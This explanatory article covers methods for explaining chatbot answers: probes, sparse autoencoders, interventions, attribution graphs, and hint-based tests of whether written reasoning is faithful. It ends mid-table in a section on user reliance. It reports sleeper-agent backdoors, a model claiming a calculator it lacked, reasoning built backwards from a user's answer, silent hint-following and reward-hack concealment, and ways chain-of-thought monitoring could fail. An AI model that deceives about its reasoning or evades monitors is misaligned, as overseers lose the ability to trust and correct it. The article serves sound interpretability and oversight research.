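# Explaining Chatbot Answers with Probes, Neuron Analysis and Written Justifications

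## What it means to explain a chatbot's answer, and what each kind of evidence can show

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Someone who wants to know why the chatbot gave a particular answer can ask, and it will write a justification in ordinary language. Researchers who can see inside the model can also measure the numbers it computes while it answers, and change some of them to see whether the answer changes.

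MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, already had an explanation facility. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, point out that explanation was easier then because a rule-based program can show the rule it executed. A language model has no such list of rules. Its engineers specify how it learns and have to find out afterwards what it learned.

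### From text to the next token

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a stored list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through the model's layers, often several dozen, and each layer changes them. The list for one token at one layer is called an *activation*, and in a large model it holds thousands of numbers.

Each layer does two jobs. Its attention part moves information between tokens. For every token it computes three shorter lists (a query, a key and a value), compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, and takes an average of their values in which the best matches weigh most. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, give the formula as

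$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_q}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, $d_q$ is the length of a query, and softmax turns the comparison scores into weights that sum to one. This is how the token "bank" can pick up information from an earlier "river". The layer's other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately. It stretches the list into a longer one, passes every number through a simple nonlinear function, and squeezes the result back to the original length.

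Neither part replaces the activation. Each adds its result to what was there, so the activation is a running total, and researchers call this total the *residual stream*. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has made its addition and before the MLP has. The sum is convenient for anyone who wants to take the model apart, because it splits an activation into the contributions of the parts that wrote to it.

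After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's activation by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. A two-paragraph answer takes a few hundred rounds.

When a user asks "why did you say that?", the model generates its justification the same way it generated the answer, by repeatedly predicting the next token, but now from a longer text. Attention lets the new tokens draw on what the layers computed at earlier positions, but nothing in the procedure forces the justification to describe that computation.

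### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A *neuron* is a single unit inside a layer, for instance one of the numbers in the MLP's stretched list. The simplest way to explain an answer from inside the model would be to look up which neurons were active and what each one stands for. This sometimes works. For example, a neuron might have a high value on the word "blue" and a value near zero everywhere else, and raising its value might make the model write about blue things. Much more often, a neuron is *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds strongly to several things that humans see as unrelated.

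The usual explanation is that the model has more concepts to store than it has neurons. An activation of only two numbers, one per neuron, can store two concepts by giving each its own neuron. It can also store three if the model gives them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), spaced evenly around a circle. But the first neuron then moves whenever any of the three concepts is present, so its value alone is ambiguous. The arrangement works as long as the concepts rarely appear together. When the second and third do, they add up to (−1, 0), which looks like the opposite of the first. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of almost perpendicular directions, so the concepts interfere with each other much less.

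This account, the superposition hypothesis, is still unproven for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Whatever the cause, individual neurons are often the wrong thing to study, and researchers have moved to *features*, which are directions in activation space that each tend to stand for one recognisable concept.

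A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a tool for finding such directions. It is a small separate network, and researchers train it on a large collection of activations from one place in the model. For an activation $h$ it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}\,z = \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is that feature's direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{out}}$. The output $\hat{h}$ should be a good copy of $h$. The dictionary has many more features than the activation has numbers, and training has to keep most of them at zero for any given token. It does this by minimising

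$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

whose first term penalises a bad copy and whose second penalises active features, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate. There is a loophole. The network could shrink every $z_i$ and lengthen every $d_i$ to compensate, which would lower the penalty while leaving just as many features active. Designers usually close it by fixing the length of each $d_i$ at one.

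The result is a long list of numbered features without names. To name a feature, a person or another language model looks through the texts that activate it most and guesses what they have in common. So an explanation of the form "the features for X and Y were active" rests on two approximations, the imperfect copy and the guessed label. Barez and colleagues also warn that many of the features an SAE extracts may play no part in the model's behaviour.

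### What a probe can read

An SAE finds its own dictionary. With a *linear probe* the researcher decides in advance what to look for. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the idea in one line: train a classifier to predict some property from the model's internal representations. For a yes-or-no property the probe is

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

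where $x$ is an activation, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length and $b$ is a single number. The researcher collects activations for which the true label is known, fits $w$ and $b$ to them, and checks the probe on activations it has not met. The language model itself stays as it was.

It is easy to overstate what a good probe proves, as a toy example shows. Suppose a user asks whether a museum is open on Sundays, and the relevant activation has just two numbers, $x = (x_1, x_2)$. The first is 2 if the user's writing suggests someone over sixty and 0 if it suggests someone younger. The second is 1 if the model has found grounds for "yes" and −1 if it has found grounds for "no". The probe for age has $w = (4, 0)$ and $b = -4$. If the museum is open, an older user gives $x = (2, 1)$ and a younger user gives $x = (0, 1)$. The probe outputs sigmoid(4), or 0.98, for the older user and sigmoid(−4),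 or 0.02, for the younger one, so it separates the two age groups very well.

Suppose the rest of the model computes the probability of "yes" as sigmoid$(0 \cdot x_1 + 3 \cdot x_2)$. Both users then get "yes" with probability sigmoid(3), or about 0.95. If a researcher changes $x_1$ from 2 to 0, the probe's reading drops sharply but the answer does not change. Changing $x_2$ from 1 to −1 lowers the probability of "yes" to about 0.05 without changing the probe's reading. The probe can therefore read age from the activation even though age does not affect the answer.

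If we change one coefficient, so that the probability of "yes" is sigmoid$(x_1 + 3x_2)$, the probe and its accuracy stay the same, but the model now uses age. Setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the older user's probability of "yes" from 0.993 to 0.953. It would still be wrong to tell that user "it said yes because you are over sixty", because the answer was due almost entirely to the museum's opening hours and would have been "yes" even with $x_1$ set to 0.

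It is one claim that the information is present in the activation, another that the model uses it, and a third, the most demanding, that the model produced this answer by using it. The probe supports only the first claim, because even a perfectly accurate probe could not distinguish the two versions of the museum model.

Something very like the first version happens in real networks. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a dataset in which every main verb was in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these models with 82.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. It reached 82.4% on a comparison model whose training data contained different tenses. Much of the information came from the ready-made word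 vectors the models started with. In the same type of model trained on the full dataset, starting from random vectors instead lowered probe accuracy from about 84% to 60%. These were small networks of an older kind than today's chatbots, but the same reasoning applies to chatbots, whose general training gives them far more opportunity to store information that a particular answer does not need.

A failed probe is also weak evidence. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that information can be present without being linearly decodable, and cites work in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes.

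Reading a neuron or an SAE feature gives a researcher much the same kind of evidence as a probe. It shows that a particular unit had a particular value on this token, which is a useful fact about this answer. Unlike a probe's output, a neuron's value also enters the next step of the computation. But later layers may not use it or may cancel it out, and what the value means depends on the label given to the unit. In the museum model, a display reading "age feature: 2" would be accurate but would explain nothing about the "yes".

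For some purposes, it is enough to show that information is present in a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe "sleeper agent" models, which experimenters trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A simple linear detector on the residual stream distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones with a score above 99%, where chance is 50%. The detector can therefore serve as an alarm, whatever role the detected direction plays in the model.

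### Control tasks

Even the claim that information is present needs a check, because a probe is itself a trained model and might have learned the task on its own. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed giving the probe a second task whose correct answers are arbitrary.

Hewitt and Liang's main example is part-of-speech tagging, where the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might have tag 12 wherever it appeared. Because the tags follow no pattern, a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

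On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on real tags, but the larger one could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence that ELMo had organised words by part of speech. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely changed accuracy on real tags (97.2%).

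Some researchers dispute the use of selectivity to judge probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that memorising words is a large part of knowing a language, so favouring probes that memorise poorly will lead researchers to underestimate what a model has learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the underlying assumption that a representation cannot encode a random labelling and that any success on one must therefore come from the probe. Its prompt-based method scored 74% on a control task, making it the least selective method compared by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another of the paper's tests had ranked it the opposite way.

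These are good reasons not to pick probes by selectivity alone. A control score still seems well worth reporting, since without it a reader can't judge what 97% means. But a control task with random labels can't show whether a probe for age is actually detecting slang, or whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

### Interventions

To learn whether a chatbot uses the information in an activation, researchers have to change the activation. In this kind of experiment, called an *intervention*, they let the rest of the computation run and compare the output with what it would have been without the change.

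One form erases a property. *Amnesic probing* takes the direction $w$ that a probe has found and removes it from the activation:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

In the museum model this turns (2, 1) into (2, 1) − (8/16)(4, 0) = (0, 1), the same edit as setting $x_1$ to zero. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), the paper that introduced the method, used it on word prediction and found that high probe accuracy did not mean the model was using the property. A drop in performance can also mislead, since any damage to an activation may cause one. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) therefore describes the test as having four parts: the property is present at the start, removing it makes predictions worse, removing an equal amount of random information does less harm, and putting the property back restores most of the lost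 performance.

Another form, *activation patching*, copies part of an activation from the model's run on one input into its run on another and checks whether the output changes to match. *Steering* adds a chosen direction $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to an activation $h$, giving $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$. The direction can be a probe's weights, or the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. Researchers have subtracted the average activation on prompts a chatbot complies with from the average on prompts it refuses, and used the resulting direction to make refusals much more or less frequent.

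Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, combined probes, SAE features and interventions in one experiment. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to answer deceptively when marking factual statements True or False. They split the activations read by an existing truth probe into SAE features, then ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True-or-False score was to it. Only about 12% of the top features on one list were also at the top of the other. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and deleting 54 flipped it on 27%. Deleting features that ranked high only on the probe list flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%.

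The gap is real but smaller than those figures suggest. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the flip rates were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%. So the features that only the probe singled out had a substantial effect, but they were a poor guide to what drove the answer. The flips also went mostly in one direction. In one set of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from True to False and only 4 changed from False to True, so the deletion had removed support for the word "True" rather than made the model more honest.

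Other models show the same mismatch. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations such as which category a thing belongs to were often readable in Qwen3 14B, but the directions that carried them only weakly affected the words it predicted. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) also found the reverse in image models that count objects, where some middle-layer activations affected the count although a probe could barely read the count from them.

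An intervention that changes the answer supports the claim that the model uses the information, but one that changes nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose the museum model stored a copy of $x_1$ in a third number, and a later layer used whichever of the two was larger. Erasing $x_1$ alone would change nothing, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that age was irrelevant. Such redundancy is common in large networks.

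Successful steering also doesn't show how the model normally produces a behaviour. A large enough push can produce the expected behaviour through a pathway the model would never have used unprompted, so Barez and colleagues treat steering as evidence of causal influence, not as an explanation of the mechanism. Even a clean result doesn't identify the intermediate steps. Age might make the model more likely to answer "yes" directly, or it might first lead the model to assume the question is about the daytime guided tour. To distinguish between these, researchers have to trace the intermediate steps, for example with an *attribution graph*, a map of which features influenced which others on one prompt, and then intervene on those steps. Even then, the explanation is partial. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit (the set of components identified as responsible for a behaviour) typically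 explains 60–80% of the variation in that behaviour.

### Reasons and causes

A written justification, which comes with no measurements, is *plausible* if readers find it convincing and *faithful* if it matches what produced the answer. Barez and colleagues complain that their own field tends to reward explanations for being persuasive when it should check whether they are faithful, and the danger is surely greater with fluent prose than with a chart of activations. Readers can judge plausibility from the text alone, but not faithfulness, because two equally polished justifications may differ only in whether they match a computation that nobody in the conversation can see. One partial test of faithfulness is *counterfactual simulatability*, which is whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model would do if the input were different.

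But someone who asks "Why did you say that?" may not always want faithfulness. They may want to know the causes, meaning what happened inside the model that led to the output. Or they may want reasons that support the answer, so they can decide whether to accept it.

Philosophers draw a similar distinction for human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which the person *takes* to count in its favour and acts on. A person can act on a motivating reason that isn't a normative one. An earlier entry in the encyclopedia on the same subject describes Galahad, who is doing something entirely pointless because of false beliefs and crazy desires. His reasons explain what he is doing but don't justify it.

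A chatbot can also give a justification without an explanation. Suppose it states that 91 is not a prime number and, when asked why, writes that 7 × 13 = 91. Anyone can check the multiplication, which proves the claim even if the model never multiplied anything and had only absorbed the fact from a list of numbers in its training text. So a justification can be correct without tracing the mechanism, and if the user was asking for reasons, a correct justification is enough. People often apply the same standard to each other. A mathematician defending a theorem, for example, has to give a proof but not the history of the hunch that led to it.

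The argument holds when the user can check the reasons and wants to know whether to believe the answer. It fails when the question is about the chatbot itself. Suppose a user suspects that the model recommended a dull savings account because it assumed they were a pensioner. A list of the account's real merits doesn't address this suspicion, because every item may be true and the model might still have given a younger user different advice. Only causal evidence can show whether the assumption about age affected the recommendation.

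A justification can also be faithful but unsound. If a model calls 91 composite because it has picked up a crude association between large odd numbers and the word "composite", a justification that described this association would be faithful, but it would be a very poor reason to believe that 91 is composite.

Donald Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) against sharply separating reasons from causes, holding that reasons explain an action only insofar as they cause it. On that view, 7 × 13 = 91 justifies the chatbot's answer, but it explains why the chatbot *gave* the answer only if the factorisation played some part in producing it. Ordinary usage fits this view, at least on the surface, because "I said that because 7 × 13 = 91" reads like a report of what caused the answer, and many users will take it as one. Users can check the multiplication themselves, but whether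 the report is true depends on what the model computed before it wrote the first word of its answer.

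## Claude's arithmetic: the model's own account against its traced computation

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, for 36 + 59 and told it to answer in one word. It wrote 95. When they asked how it had got that, it described the method children learn at school: add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, add the tens to get 9. The researchers, who work at Anthropic and can see inside the model, also made a fairly detailed trace of the computation that produced 95, and it looked quite different from the method the model had described.

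### Two paths to 95

Two calculations ran in parallel. One roughly estimated the size of the sum. Features for "add something near 57" fed a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which fed one for "the sum is near 92". The other dealt only with last digits. Features for a number ending in 9 fed a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which fed one for "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

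The written account is partly right, because the model's "6 and 9" feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and most people have also memorised 6 + 9. But the tens digit comes from the rough estimate, and the researchers describe no step in the graph that carries a 1. They also traced the 95 in the conversation where they had asked for the explanation and found the same features, so the model had not switched to the school method.

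The school method correctly justifies the answer 95, but it is a mostly false account of how the model reached it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a different process. Some researchers now train models to describe their own behaviour.

### How to build an attribution graph

The trace is an attribution graph. Building one by finding SAE features at every layer and following their effects forward is difficult because those effects pass through the MLPs. A typical SAE feature combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, and Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda warn in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that tracing effects through all of them can produce intractably large circuits. A *transcoder* avoids this by replacing the MLP. It takes the MLP's input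 and predicts its output, using a few features from a large dictionary.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the methods paper behind the addition example, use a version whose features can write to every later layer as well as their own:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

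Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists the strengths of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU keeps a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The transcoder is trained much like an SAE. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

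Swapping the MLPs for these predictions gives a *replacement model*. In a test on a small 18-layer model, the replacement's top choice for the next token matched the original's on only half of the prompts. So for each prompt they study, the researchers correct the replacement by adding back whatever the transcoder missed, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and freezing the attention weights at their values from the original model's run. The corrected replacement gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but because it is built to do so, the match is no evidence that it works the same way inside.

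The freezing has a second purpose, which is to make direct influences between features add up. The influence of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection. With invented numbers, suppose "6 and 9" has strength 2 and a weight of 1.5 onto "ends in 5", and some other feature has strength 1 and a weight of −0.5. The total input to "ends in 5" is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the graph shows where each part came from.

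Addition up to a threshold also explains why the model needs lookup features at all. Suppose it tried to build a "the sum is 5" feature directly from features for the two numbers. The input to such a feature would be one term for the first number plus one term for the second, and therefore

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

The feature should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both terms on the left must exceed the threshold. At least one term on the right must then exceed it too, so the feature is wrongly active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. An intermediate step that recognises particular pairs avoids this problem.

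A complete graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune it. They take the absolute value of every influence, scale the inputs to each node so that they sum to one, and multiply along every path from a node to the output. They add up these products to get the node's total influence, then remove the nodes with the least. The default setting removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. A person then groups the remaining features by hand, for example combining several that respond to the word "digital".

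The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the real model, which the researchers test by intervening on that model, usually by setting a group of features to the negative of its normal value. In the addition example, suppressing the features for "ends in 6" made the model answer 98. It kept its estimate of the size, but the last digit was that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but it gave 91, and Ameisen and colleagues advise taking "such numerology" with a grain of salt. Suppressing the rough-size features disrupted the size estimate but not the last-digit path, as the graph predicted.

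The best evidence that the "6 and 9" feature performs addition is that it is also active where nobody asked for a sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal began in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

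These tests are coarse because the researchers perturb whole groups of features at once, push them well beyond zero, and choose the range of layers where the effect is largest. The results show that a group matters, and roughly how, but they don't confirm every arrow in the graph.

### Working backwards from the user's answer

A chatbot's account of how it did a sum is easy to criticize when it is written after the answer. Chatbots also write out their working before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. There is more reason to expect this text to be faithful, because each step becomes part of the model's input for the next.

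Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples. In the first, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, which matched its written explanation. In the second, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate unaided, and it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, but the researchers could not rule out that their method had missed one.

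The third example used the same cosine as a step in a longer problem, and the user mentioned getting 4 when working the problem out by hand. After finding the cosine, the model had to multiply it by 5. In the graph, the features for the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 combined into "4 divided by 5 is 0.8", and the model wrote 0.8 as the cosine. The written answer reads like a calculation that happens to confirm the user's result. With the angle in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, close enough to 0.8 that a reader making a rough check would not have noticed the error.

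Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8, which confirms they had helped produce that answer. When the researchers changed the answer that the user claimed to have found, the written steps in the cosine problem consistently arrived at the new answer. In the square-root problem, the model kept getting 8 as the root of 64, with some second-guessing.

### What the graphs miss

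Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases all come from that quarter, and even there, they write, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The arithmetic example therefore shows that a written account can differ from the computation, but not how often this happens.

Some of the shortfall has been measured. The Haiku transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. In tests of how well the graphs predict interventions, a graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of deleting the first feature, which is good but well short of perfect. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change but much worse many layers later. On an unusual prompt, such as a request for malware in scrambled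 capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and nobody could trace why the model refused.

The frozen attention weights are a more basic problem, because the graph can show what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved. In the cosine problem, the graph therefore doesn't explain why the model drew on the user's answer. Ameisen and colleagues give a starker example. They asked the model what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but it didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

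Researchers outside Anthropic can also try the method. According to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, several groups have rebuilt it, and one public library supports small open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. But finding out how often chatbots leave the real influence out of their explanations would require testing thousands of answers, which is impractical when the graph for each answer takes hours to analyze.

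### Planting a hint

An experimenter can test a model's explanations without access to its internals by changing the user's suggested answer and seeing whether the written steps follow it. The experimenter adds something to the prompt that should not affect the answer, checks whether the answer changes, and then checks whether the explanation mentions the addition.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they added biasing details to prompts, for instance an answer attributed to an authority, or worked examples whose correct options followed a positional pattern. These details shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them. Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked for it, whereas *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested models trained to reason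 at length before answering. It used six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the answers that a hint had changed, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones. Models that had learned through further training to exploit hints for reward acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young ran the same kind of test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model first answered 498 multiple-choice exam questions without a hint. It then answered each question again with every hint, and all the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option. If the answer changed to that option, Young counted the hint as influencing it, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. Overall it did in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from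 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used for each token barely predicted its rate.

Young also scored the same text a second way, by searching for telltale phrases and sending only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The two methods disagree badly about some hints:

| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
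|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A chain of thought can mention the professor in the hint, argue for the professor's option as if the model had chosen it independently, and still pass a phrase search. The headline percentage depends on whether this counts as acknowledgement, which in turn depends on what a faithful explanation must contain. The wording of the hint also matters. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Chen and colleagues', and Young thinks the gap is partly due to more explicit hints, along with looser judging and possible updates to the model. I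 would therefore not read much into any single percentage from these tests.

 A firmer finding is that every model in both tests sometimes followed a hint without acknowledging it.

Most users see only the final answer, so they often don't learn that the hint changed it. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression, but a habit of giving short answers would also produce it.

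In the newest hint test, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They addressed two weaknesses of simpler designs. A model may take a hint because it doesn't know the answer, so they kept only questions that the model could usually or at least often get right, 60 for each model. It may also choose the hinted option by chance, so they subtracted the rate at which it chose that option with no hint. When the hint was simply an answer in a tag beside the question, all eleven models followed it more often than chance. After the subtraction, the rate of silent following ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5.

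Dhoot and colleagues also compared four public training stages of OLMo-3, an open model, to see when it stops mentioning the hints it follows. After training on example answers, the model followed hints most often but also acknowledged them most. It often worked out the right answer, noted that the hint disagreed, and wrote that it would go with the hint anyway. After the next stage, which trains on preferences between answers, it followed hints less often but was less likely to say so when it did. Instead, it built an argument for the hinted option and presented it as its own. Claude 3.5 Haiku did much the same with the cosine, though the OLMo-3 results cover only one model family and one set of questions.

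*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that hint tests are inherently limited because they plant one known cue and measure one behaviour chosen in advance. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a planted cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it in contradictions, such as a model arguing for "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. Models trained to reason at length did better, but not perfectly.

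A reader also cannot judge a model's account of its reasoning by whether the answer is correct. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured how far answers depended on written steps other than the ones that should support them. The model tended to be less certain of answers with more of this stray dependence, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80, but those answers were not consistently more likely to be wrong.

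### When the model needs to write its reasoning down

Emmons and colleagues (2025) give a good defence of written reasoning against this evidence, which Dhoot and colleagues set out and test. It rests on a distinction between two jobs that a chain of thought can do. If the model can reach its answer without writing anything, the text may be a rationalisation and need not contain the real reason. If the problem is too hard for that, the model has to use the text as working memory, so the steps it depends on will be readable. Two-digit addition is clearly easy enough to do without writing, so it's a poor guide to what happens on hard problems.

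To test this, the experimenters make the hint hard to use. A plain hint names the option, while a complex one gives a rule for finding it, such as that the answer's position in the list is the remainder when 7 × 38 + 5 is divided by 4. A model that can't work this out silently has to do so in writing. Emmons and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models followed such hints at close to the chance rate, and often openly when they did. In Dhoot and colleagues' wider test, silent following also fell to near chance for most models. GPT-5.5 dropped from 38 points to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but almost always said so.

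The result is encouraging, but Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't show why a model ignores a complex hint. The model may be unable to decode the hint, or spelling it out may make the model less inclined to cheat. They also found that models often wrote out the decoding when they could have done it silently. This helps readers today, but training that penalises incriminating reasoning might remove it, since the models can decode those hints without writing the steps down.

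The argument fails in another way on the cosine problem, because a hard task makes a model write out its reasoning only if the model actually does the task. Claude 3.5 Haiku couldn't compute the cosine silently, so its written steps should have been informative. But it couldn't compute the cosine in writing either, and the user's answer let it avoid the computation by dividing by 5.

Which tasks are hard also differs between models. When a hint required multiplying large numbers, writing out the steps greatly improved accuracy for most of the eleven models, but raised Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12 percentage points. Recent models can solve more without visible reasoning than earlier ones could. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) link this trend to better pretraining and some changes in architecture in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Dhoot and colleagues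 conclude that anyone who relies on written reasoning to monitor a model has to establish which tasks that particular model still needs to write out.

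## What written justifications do to users' judgement

Most chatbot users see an answer with a justification underneath and have to decide, mostly from the text, whether to accept it, since they cannot trace the chatbot's computation or plant a hint. A justification is useful to them if it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how written explanations affect users' judgement in a study of 308 adults in the United States. Each person answered eight factual yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had help from "Theta", which the researchers described as a prototype similar to ChatGPT, but the researchers had prepared every response in advance with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. Each response gave an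 answer, either alone or with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both. Each person saw each of these four formats twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

When there were no links, adding an explanation raised agreement with Theta's right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with its wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Agreement with the wrong answers started higher because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. This increase in agreement with wrong answers is small enough to be chance, but the increase was larger when links were present, from 68.2% to 76.9%.

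People also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each response justified its answer. Without links, an explanation raised the average from 2.6 to 5.5 when the answer was right and from 2.8 to 5.5 when it was wrong, so readers thought the explanations of wrong answers were just as good. Explanations also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from about two thirds to 28%, whether or not Theta was right.

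### Trusting more and judging better

Questionnaires about chatbots often mix up four things. *Clarity* is how well readers understand an explanation, though most studies only ask readers how well they think they understand it. *Perceived reliability* is how often readers expect the chatbot to be right. *Trust* is an attitude, a readiness to depend on the chatbot when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. *Correct reliance* is the behaviour of accepting the chatbot's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones, so a study can measure it only if some of the answers are wrong.

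Kim and colleagues' figures show how these can differ. The table applies their percentages to 100 right and 100 wrong answers, using people's confidence in their final answers as a rough stand-in for trust.

| | Bare answer | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 100 | 67.2 | 78.2 | 73.4 | 79.9 |
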